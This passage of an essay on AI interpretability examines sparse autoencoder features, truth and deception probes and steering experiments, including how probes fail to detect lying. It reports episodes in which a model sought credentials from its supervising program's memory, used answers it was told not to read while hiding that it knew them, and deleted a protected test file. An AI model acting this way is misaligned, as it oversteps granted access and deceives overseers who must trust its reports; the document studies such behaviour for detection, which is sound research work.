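This is a reasonable measure of how varied the examples look to us, but it doesn't show that the feature has several contents. Cappelen and Dever's data-mining system found a single property in some patients, a flock of birds and an area of high pressure. A feature for that property would produce clusters about hospitals, birds and the weather, each with a sensible label. An interpreter would conclude that the feature stood for three things, although it stood for one property that nobody has a word for.

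### Dictionaries that differ between runs

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different features, so the features themselves are in doubt as well as their labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same texts in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger.

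Features that appeared in only one run had lower-scoring labels on average, but some of their labels were excellent. One feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a label that scored 0.87, even though the feature's nearest match in the other run pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature would appear in a second run.

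It may seem strange that two different sets of features can describe the same activations. Take a layer with only two dimensions, and suppose its activation on some text is $(3,4)$. One autoencoder has learned the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, while another has learned $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Both can rebuild the activation exactly:

$$(3,4) = 3\,(1,0) + 4\,(0,1) \qquad\qquad (3,4) = 5\,(0.6,0.8) + 0\,(-0.8,0.6)$$

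If the first two directions had the labels "law" and "French", the first autoencoder would describe the text as legal and French. The second would have one active feature, perhaps with the label "French law". Training penalises total activity, which is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so it favours the second description here. But on a text with the activation $(3,0)$, the second autoencoder would need a negative entry, which it can't have, and the first would do better. The directions training produces depend on how common each kind of text is and, if the totals are close, on where training started.

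In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that something like this happens in real networks. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. About half of the features (52%) reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were concentrated in a lower-dimensional region that was much the same in every run, but each autoencoder divided that region into features differently.

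They then built an artificial case in which they knew the true features, with 80 spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more crowded into a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a one-in-four chance of reappearing in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues say this shows how instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

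Quine's linguist had a similar problem with "gavagai", since rabbits and their attached parts are two ways of dividing up the same thing. If the network uses a whole region, there may be no fact about which directions within it are the real features, and so little sense in arguing over their labels. The unstable features in GPT-2 tended to be for word fragments, punctuation and the like. A feature for something as abstract as deception could be among the stable half, and retraining the autoencoder a few times would be a good way to check. More training text helps only up to a point, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

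Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few of the resulting features were stable across retraining, yet their labels could still get high scores. Even random weights turn different words into different activations, so a feature may be active on a particular word for that reason alone, and a label can still predict when it is active. A high score therefore shows that the label describes when the feature is active, but it doesn't show that the network has learned a concept.

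### What more text can repair

Some of these failures would disappear with more text. Suppose that two labels disagree on a fraction $p$ of the texts of some kind. The chance that a random sample of $n$ such texts includes at least one on which they disagree is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose the labels "coffee" and "the letters *coff*" disagree on one text in 10,000, because that text mentions a coffin but no coffee. A sample of 1,000 texts has less than a 10% chance of including such a text, while a sample of 50,000 has more than a 99% chance. The interpreter still has to notice it, which she won't if she reads only the top twenty texts. But this is a sampling problem, as are the "French" feature with its 9% recall, the mathematics feature that is inactive on algebra, and the BERT neuron whose top sentences changed with the collection. A larger or more varied sample would show more accurately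 which inputs activate the feature.

If $p$ is zero, the formula gives zero for every $n$. The two labels are then coextensive over texts of that kind, and by the equal-score proof, adding ten million more such texts would leave the scores exactly equal. But $p$ depends on the kind of text. "Deception" and "talk of trickery" might cover the same texts in the interpreter's collection but different ones among her colleague's messages to suppliers.

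To separate such labels, the interpreter has to think of the rival label first and then find or write a text that fits only one of the two, just as Carnap's linguists needed a picture of a horse with a horn. Researchers have begun to do this systematically for probes. If two labels fit exactly the same possible texts, no text can separate them, and she will need other evidence, such as what the network does differently when someone changes the feature.

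## Probes tested where two concepts come apart

A researcher can label a probe's training texts herself and still be wrong about what the probe detects, because her labels cover only those texts. If there were only ten possible inputs and she labelled six, each of the other four could fall under the concept or outside it, so $2^4 = 16$ different concepts would fit her labels. The trained probe would sort the four in one of these 16 ways, and her labels fit the other 15 as well as they fit the one she had in mind.

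Say she labels "Paris is in France", "Rome is in Italy" and "Iron is a metal" as true, and "Paris is in Japan", "Rome is in Peru" and "Iron is a gas" as false. Four of the concepts that fit these labels would sort the remaining inputs like this:

| New statement | True | Widely believed | A judge with an encyclopedia would accept it | True and free of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bats are blind" | no | yes | no | no |
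| "Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the Sun" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A wrong date for a minor battle, which the encyclopedia misprints | no | no | yes | no |
| "Paris is not in Japan" | yes | yes | yes | no |

Labelling one more statement halves the number of concepts that fit. If she labels "Paris is not in Japan" as true, eight remain, and "true and free of 'not'" isn't one of them. A real network accepts far too many texts for her to narrow the concepts to one this way. The form of the probe also rules out some concepts, because a linear probe must separate instances from non-instances with one threshold. Training tends to find the difference that stands out most in the activations, which helps her only if that difference is the one between true and false statements.

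She can choose new statements on which the rivals disagree, much as intensions separate "has a heart" from "has a kidney" by including further possible worlds. But unlike an intension, which covers every possible world, a dataset covers only the cases somebody thought to write down.

### Truth and the word "not"

In their 2023 paper, Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained each probe on five of these topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one topic. It did fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, got similar results with a larger network, LLaMA 30B, and then tried negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score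 about 50%. These are the percentages that probes on three late layers classified correctly:

| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negations of scientific facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| The same negations, after training on the original facts and 550 other negations | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |

Changing the topic was a weak test, because "true and free of 'not'" carries over to a new topic as easily as "true" does. In an extreme example, *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies and honest answers about 12 facts in one subject, such as geography, and the probe perfectly distinguished lies from honest answers in science and history. But every lie followed a prompt proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe may have detected the game rather than the lying.

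A probe trained only on statements without "not" can do worse than guessing on negated ones. Suppose the activations record whether a statement is true ($t$) and whether it would be true without its "not" ($u$), each coded as 1 for yes and −1 for no, and let the probe's score be $at + bu$. If a statement contains no "not", then $u = t$ and the score is $(a+b)t$. If it does, then $u = -t$ and the score is $(a-b)t$. Training therefore constrains only the sum $a+b$. If that sum is positive but $b$ is greater than $a$, the probe classifies every training statement correctly and every negated statement incorrectly.

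*Truth is Universal*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler, found two directions of this kind in real networks. Training on both plain and negated statements separated them, and the resulting classifier correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the layer also matters. Its probes were trained on the same plain facts with the same labels, and from layer 4 onwards they were nearly perfect on such facts. But the probes in layers 4 to 10 got negations almost exactly backwards, while those in the middle layers handled them well.

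Williams and colleagues credit Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism with shaping the next round of experiments, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024). Marks and Tegmark built new datasets of simple, unambiguous statements, including ones about the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, each with a negated version. They also checked whether their probes tracked how likely a text was, since true sentences are often more likely than false ones. A very simple probe, the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, did as well as a trained classifier. The new datasets and the likelihood check were real progress because they let researchers test two rival explanations of a probe's success that earlier datasets had left open.

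### Training without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels altogether. Their probe receives a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, gives each a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and adjusts itself to minimise the average of

$$\bigl(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\bigr)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Neither term depends on which statement is true. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, but 62.1% for GPT-J, the only network they tested with the same basic design as the GPT series.

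When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B, the probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for statements without "not" and 0.035 for statements with it. It had learned to detect the word "not", which meets both requirements as well as truth does. Burns and colleagues had foreseen this problem and rescaled each group's activations to hide the difference, but the same rescaling didn't help here.

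Hiding the word "not" from the probe more effectively might fix that failure. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem is deeper, because many properties besides truth are coherent in the required way. One of their examples is "true and commonly believed". This is slightly awkward, because the numbers add up to 1 only if the probe treats the negated sentence as "false or not commonly believed", with both conditions applying to the original sentence. "Believed by most people" is a simpler example. If most people think bats are blind, a probe for popular belief gives "Bats are blind" a 1 and "Bats are not blind" a 0, which satisfies the formula. Coherence constrains how the answers fit together but leaves open what they are about, as does the truth of a set of sentences under permuted interpretations.

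### Lies, instructions and roles

Recent studies have moved from testing probes on statements that researchers supply to testing them on answers that networks give. They usually report AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one (or an honest answer above a lie). A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe gets every pair backwards. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, finds scores above 0.96 on clean test sets but severe failures when the data change. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, a change of style had little effect on truth probes, but negation or a switch to a different collection of exam questions made them fail.

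*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe's bad score can mislead researchers about the network. In a simple game, the prompt contains a fact, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1", and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The network is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. After training with rewards, Gemma 2 9B lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. This score makes it look as if the network had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

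But with allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so the probe ranks a pair correctly for the prescribed answer whenever it ranks that pair wrongly for truth. The two scores must therefore add up to 1, and the failed truth probe scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations. It had about twice as many training examples and may have read a stored copy of the prompt, so the result shows only that the information was still in the activations. In another experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

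Because the prompt stipulates the facts, Jayabahu can vary the truth and the listener independently, much as a logician varies extensions from world to world. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, do something similar with several rivals at once. They had three networks answer about 1,500 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in one of 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by noticing the role. In the second, the true and the false answer both follow the role's prompt. Three further tests set truth against a single rival:

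- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer the more likely one.
- **Role's belief:** the prompt gives a character a false belief but doesn't require the character to voice it.
- **Obedience:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

These are some of the scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Own prompt | Same role prompt | Likelihood | Role's belief | Obedience |
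|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest answers and lies, each followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

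All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on obedience, and the exception got most pairs backwards in the first test. They had apparently learned something close to "does as instructed", which usually coincides with honesty because developers train networks to be honest. The new probe's training data include prompts that order the network to answer wrongly, with labels that follow the facts. Its three perfect scores are unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed those data to separate truth from concepts like obedience. Its score of 0.976 is more impressive, because the training data included no examples involving flat-earthers or medieval physicians.

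The labels are also open to question. On the usual account, an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the answer the network gives as an ordinary assistant, reasoning that the user receives the same falsehood either way. That is sensible for safety, but a probe that followed the role's beliefs would fail their test even if it detected those beliefs accurately.

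The third row of the table is a method from *Did you lie?* (2026). Its probe reads the network's activations at its yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question. The training prompts tell the network to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Without the denials, "lied" would coincide with "is about to say yes". But "lied" still coincided with "was told to lie" throughout the training data. This may partly explain why the probe, like the study's other activation-based detectors, did much worse on 13 networks trained to lie.

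*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that its probe had a median score of 0.94 on seven of those networks, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The new probe was trained on far more varied data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. That variety probably helped, but the probe also reads six layers and many tokens instead of one of each, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data. Transfer is much better than it was in 2023, but a probe with a score of 0.94 still ranks about one pair in seventeen wrongly.

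A perfect lie detector might not have helped the colleague with his ten thousand messages to suppliers. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, points out that using truth probes to find deception assumes that deception and lying are coextensive. Berger's experiments with three networks show that some can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. Someone who wants a deception probe therefore needs training cases where one occurs without the other.

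### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Deception also involves more than a concept. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that if *kill* and *humans* are both active in a network, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". To tell these apart, an interpreter has to identify a whole proposition. The interpreter also has to identify the network's attitude to that proposition, because the network could believe it, have it as a goal, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call these *propositional attitudes*. Chalmers wants researchers to work towards a "thought log" that would record them as they occur. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win.

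Most probes detect concepts, but a few detect whole propositions. Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes on a network that read about a miniature world, and could tell from its activations whether a key was in a chest. Jiahai Feng and colleagues combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the three probes can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, without a separate probe for each pairing of person and country.

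Attitudes are harder to probe for, because training a probe requires cases where the researcher already knows the answer. She knows where the key is in a story she wrote, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to label a network's goals without independent information about them. This matters for detecting deception, which requires an intention. A network writing a spy novel may represent the same propositions as one cheating a supplier. To tell them apart, the researcher would need cases that keep the propositions the same but change what the network is trying to do with them.

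Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. He can make excellent forecasts by reversing whatever his uncle predicts, but those forecasts aren't his uncle's beliefs, and his uncle doesn't invest by them. A probe might likewise extract accurate verdicts from information that the network never uses as a verdict. In a later paper, from 2025, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for calling an internal state a belief:

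- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things that the network has had a good chance to learn.
- **Coherence:** it treats logically related statements consistently, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the network relies on it in producing its output.

The more fully a state meets these criteria, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Tests on negations help assess coherence, and tests on new topics help assess uniformity. Only experiments that change the activations can establish that the model uses the state.

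### Rivals that no dataset has separated

Each new dataset rules out only the rivals its authors thought of. On another network, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect in all three tests that set truth against a single rival, but it scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role's prompt. It was tracking something that usually accompanies truth but accompanied falsehood in those conversations, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what it is. They expect that many more such rivals exist and that some may make their own probe fail.

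The rival "what a human judge would say" is especially hard to rule out because a human judge usually supplies the labels. If the judge mistakenly marks a false statement as true, a probe that predicts her judgement will fit the data better than one that detects truth. Using only statements that are easy to check avoids such mistakes, but then every true statement in the data is also one that people can easily verify. A researcher can separate the two by inventing a setting in which she decides what is true and describes a judge who gets it wrong. She would still have to show that a probe trained on such stories works on real questions that nobody can answer, which are the ones where she would most like to rely on it.

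Other rival concepts apply to the same things in every possible case. Assuming ordinary logic, a statement is true if and only if its negation is false, so no dataset can distinguish a probe for "true" from a probe for "has a false negation". Someone monitoring a network for lies can ignore the difference, because the two probes would always give the same result. The difference matters only to someone who wants to know how the network computes that result, and they would have to study its workings, as with Carnap's robot.

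## Experiments that change a feature and record the effect

To find out whether and how a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature while the network is running and see what happens to the output. This kind of experiment, called an intervention, reveals part of the feature's role, meaning the difference the feature makes to what the network does next. It doesn't reveal the feature's extension, because it doesn't test which inputs activate the feature.

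### Steering, ablation and interchange

Let $h$ be a layer's activation vector on some input, and let $d$ be a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The simplest intervention is steering. The researcher runs the network as far as the chosen layer, adds a multiple of the direction, and lets the later layers carry on from the result:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. An interpreter could amplify the "deception" feature while the network writes to suppliers. If the network begins to misstate delivery dates, the feature has something to do with deceiving people. If it begins to write about con men, the feature looks more like a feature for the topic of deception.

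In clamping, a close relative of steering, the researcher holds a feature at a fixed value. Ronge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic clamped a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" at five times its highest normal value. Before the change, the network answered "Walk" when asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. With the feature clamped, it answered "Walk across the bridge". This supports the label, although a feature for bridges alone would have had the same effect.

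Ablation removes a feature altogether, by subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along its direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the feature's value from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. The network produced the copied value itself, whereas steering with a large $\alpha$ can push a feature to a value that no text would give it.

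These experiments can separate features that no collection of texts separates. Suppose an interpreter has found two directions, $H$ and $K$, which are both active on texts about the dog, the hen and the trout and inactive on texts about the jellyfish and the sponge. The labels "heart" and "kidney" fit each of them equally well. She removes one direction at a time and asks the network two questions about the hen:

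| | Which organ pumps its blood? | Which organ filters its blood? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | the heart | the kidney |
| $H$ removed | no clear answer | the kidney |
| $K$ removed | the heart | no clear answer |

Results like these would give her good reason to label $H$ "heart" and $K$ "kidney". Removing $H$ alone creates a combination that never occurs when the network processes text. Carnap's intensions separate the two predicates by adding a possible world in which the hen has no kidney, whereas the intervention changes only the network.

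However, if $H$ and $K$ were always active together and to the same degree, a sparse autoencoder would probably merge them, because its training penalizes total activity. Two features at right angles, each active to degree 1, have a total activity of 2, while one feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The interpreter would then find a single feature, and removing it would spoil both answers. An interpreter can use an intervention to tell two features apart only after someone has found a direction for each.

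### One function, two procedures

Interchange interventions can also test a hypothesis about how a network computes something. Suppose a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third to their sum. A researcher thinks she has found the part that holds the intermediate sum. She runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, and copies the state of that part into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If she is right, the output should change from 6 to 12, because the network is now adding 9 and 3. If the part holds only the first number, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

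Causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2021, generalizes this kind of test. The researcher writes a simple algorithm and pairs each of its variables with a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change in the network. This is much stricter than requiring the same answers, because the two must also agree when a researcher changes the intermediate steps. Williams and colleagues note that the theory allows descriptions at several levels, each suited to a different purpose.

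The extra demand matters because quite different procedures can give the same answers. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They found two procedures, named the Clock and the Pizza. Both place the numbers around a circle, so with 12 numbers, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°.

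- The Clock adds the two angles, which it can do by multiplying coordinates. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.
- The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two positions. For 5 and 9, this midpoint lies in the direction 210°. The midpoints for 0 and 2, for 1 and 1 and for 3 and 11 all lie on the same line through the centre, as do those for other pairs that add up to 2. The network can therefore read the answer from the line.

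The Pizza procedure works poorly for opposite numbers like 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The trained networks used several circles with different spacings, so numbers opposite each other on one circle needn't be opposite on another. With these additional circles, both procedures add correctly.

An intervention can reveal whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza. In an idealised version with one circle, we move the point for 5 halfway to the centre without changing its direction. The Clock still gives 2, because the two points' angles have the same sum as before. In the Pizza, the midpoint moves to 240°, on the line for pairs that add up to 4, so the answer changes to 4.

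If meanings are procedures, as Tichý and Moschovakis held, these networks attach different meanings to "+". By the same reasoning, a person who adds on her fingers and one who adds in columns mean different things by "+", which seems strange, since surely both can mean addition. An intervention can show that two procedures differ, but we need a theory of meaning to decide whether the meanings differ too.

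### When a feature counts as representing something

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions in 2023 for saying that a part of a network represents a property:

1. The part's activity carries information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to do its task.
3. The part can misrepresent, so that it indicates the property when the property is absent.

A probe can test the first condition, and ablation can test the second, but testing the third requires a more specific change. Suppose a state seems to represent whether a sentence's subject is plural. A researcher gives the network "The dog" and changes the state from singular to plural. If the network continues with "bark" instead of "barks", it has treated a singular subject as plural.

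Ronge and colleagues use a shorter test from Timo Freiesleben. Part of a network represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if changing it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. This test covers how the network uses the part but does not cover error. With Harding's third condition, we can also say that a dog detector mistook a fox at dusk for a dog.

These conditions are a good check on a proposed content, and they rule out many features that a label alone would have let through, but the researcher has to choose the property before she can apply any of them. The fox counts as an error if she tests the detector for "dog", but not if she tests it for "dog, or fox at dusk", and the detector may pass either test.

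### A feature for risky code

Anthropic's 2026 system card for the language model Claude Mythos Preview shows that a feature's label can be a poor guide to the feature's effects. In one episode, a user asked an early version of the network to fix a bug and submit the result with a digital signature, but the network had no credentials for signing. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The network then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout the episode, and most active when the network proposed reading that memory.

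There are two obvious guesses about what this feature does. It might be part of a plan to do something risky, in which case amplifying it should make the search for credentials more likely. Or it might be a warning, in which case suppressing it should make the network more reckless. Anthropic restarted the episode many times with different amounts of steering, and neither guess was right:

| Steering | Effect on the search for credentials | What the network did instead |
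|---|---|---|
| Feature suppressed | less frequent | pursued the task by ordinary means |
| Feature moderately amplified | less frequent | called the task unsafe and refused |

Anthropic explains this by saying that the feature makes the risky idea available at low levels and triggers a refusal at high levels. In some other episodes, moderate amplification did make the bad behaviour more common, but refusals replaced it at higher strengths.

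The label identified the topic accurately but didn't indicate whether the network would use that topic to act or to stop, and on this account the network does both. An engineer who suppressed the feature to make the network safer would have succeeded in this episode, but she could not have predicted that from the label, and she might have removed a refusal somewhere else.

The explanation is less certain than the steering results. To support it, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with directions for emotions, and the ten closest were all for negative, agitated states such as disgust and rage. But even the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. That is higher than one would expect by chance among thousands of dimensions, but the two directions are still far from identical. The graph of the effect also comes from a single episode.

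Anthropic took records of sessions in which the network had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut them off just before that point, and had the network continue. Steering along the emotion directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" unexpectedly made destructive actions more common, an effect that reading peaceful texts would not have revealed. The steering also reduced the amount of reasoning the network wrote before acting, which probably explains the increase.

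Anthropic also monitored the network's training by tracking features related to deception, cheating and similar concepts. Such a feature could be active because the network was misbehaving, reading about misbehaviour or writing a story with a dishonest character. Anthropic sensibly had another language model filter out the harmless cases before people reviewed the rest. In doing so, it effectively acknowledged that the features' activity doesn't show whether the network is deceiving someone or processing text about deception.

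### Directions that lead to words

An interpreter can also label a feature by its effects on the output. The last step in a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Multiplying $W_U$ by a feature's direction therefore shows which tokens the feature promotes. Anthropic's displays list these tokens beside the texts that activate the feature most, and the two lists can suggest different labels. For example, a feature that was active on texts about fraud but promoted "sorry" and "cannot" would look more like part of a refusal than a feature for fraud.

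This shortcut works best in the last few layers. Earlier layers may use different coordinates, so multiplying by $W_U$ straight away can give nonsense. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this by measuring how a small change in one layer affects the last layer. For example, if a nudge of 0.01 in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.02 on one text and by 0.04 on another, the rates are 2 and 4, and the average is 3. A matrix called the Jacobian holds such rates for every pair of entries in the two layers. The lens averages it over a thousand texts and over the current and later positions in each:

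$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at position $t$. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in layer $\ell$ that tends to make the network produce one particular token, now or later. The researcher reads an activation by listing the tokens whose directions match it best.

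Averaging over many texts removes effects that are peculiar to one. *The Story So Far*, Astral Codex Ten's guide to interpretability methods, gives the example of a British speaker discussing the Napoleonic Wars. There, "enemy" might make "France" more likely, but the connection should disappear over a thousand varied texts.

Gurnee and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The token "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the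 network uses something like "spider" to reach its answer, which a list of texts that activate the direction couldn't have shown.

They then tested whether one direction has the same role everywhere. They showed the network a passage in Spanish, exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the lens, and set it different tasks:

| Task | Normal output | Output after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
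| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language | correct | correct |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether or not the exchange had an effect. The direction was active in every task, but the network used it to write about the language and not to write in it. So the "Spanish" direction doesn't have a single role. Since the network kept writing in Spanish after the exchange, something else in its activations must carry information about which language to write in.

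The lens can also miss information. When the network continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place without any numbers appearing in the lens. Numbers did appear when Gurnee and colleagues asked it how long the lines were, and changing them changed the answer. The colleague who checked ten thousand messages could use the lens to look for "deceive" or "trick", but their absence would not show that the network was not deceiving anyone, because it might mislead suppliers as automatically as it breaks lines. The lens also covers only concepts that a single token expresses, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases.

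The lens gives a direction's average role, which is its tendency to lead to a word. It gives neither an extension nor an intension, because it doesn't define the "spider" direction by the inputs that activate it. But unlike feature 41,207, the direction is connected to a word that people already use. If the network's word "spider" refers to spiders because people used it for them, perhaps the direction that leads to that word refers to spiders too. This inference is appealing for "spider", since the direction also supplies the right number of legs. It is weaker in general because a state can lead to a word without sharing its meaning, as thirst leads people to say "water".

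### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer methods give whole sentences instead of single words. For the Mythos system card, Anthropic trained an earlier version of the network to summarize the content of one activation vector, and calls the result an activation verbalizer. In one episode, the network accidentally came across the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read. It used the answer and chose a wider margin of error to avoid suspicion. One verbalizer output was "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

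A sentence like this names a proposition and attributes an attitude towards it, which is what Chalmers wanted from a thought log and what a feature's label can't do. But it also makes more claims than a label does, and any of them could be false. Anthropic warns that verbalizers may invent details, but it considers it solid evidence that the activations represent a concept when that concept keeps coming up, especially at several positions in a text.

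Repetition is weaker evidence than that suggests, because the same verbalizer may make the same mistake each time it reads neighbouring activations. In another episode, the network deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about a tenth of the tokens, although the network never wrote about grading and the sparse autoencoder had no active feature for graders. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected the autoencoder was too small. That may be right, but the prompt had told the network what its "reward" depended on, so the verbalizer could have inferred a grader from traces of the prompt in the activations, even if the network wasn't using the idea. Anthropic says it didn't test whether this apparent awareness affected the network's behaviour.

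Anthropic did run such a test for a related case. It compared pairs of prompts to find directions for being tested or monitored, then suppressed those directions to reduce the network's apparent awareness of evaluations. The network then mentioned evaluations less often and cooperated somewhat more with people who wanted to misuse it. Suppressing directions built from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or no statistically significant ones. This control matters because pushing activations in any direction might change how a network behaves. With it, the result is decent evidence that these directions affect behaviour, though the effects on deception were small.

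One could also check a sentence by trying to recover the activation from it. Astral Codex Ten describes natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and then turn the text back into activations. If the recovered activation is close to the original, the text must contain most of the information. But if the half that writes the text swapped "supplier" and "customer" everywhere, and the half that reads it had learned the same swap, the activation would be recovered just as accurately even though every sentence about a supplier would be wrong. Starting both halves from a network that already uses English makes this less likely, but accurate recovery doesn't rule it out, for the same reason that true sentences stay true under a permutation.

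### How much an intervention supports

Researchers often describe their results in words that go further than their experiments. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability claims generalise only as far as the causal evidence for them. They use a ladder of three kinds of question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with a network's refusals of harmful requests as the example:

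- Does an activation go together with refusal? If so, one can predict refusals from that layer, but the network may not use the activation to refuse.
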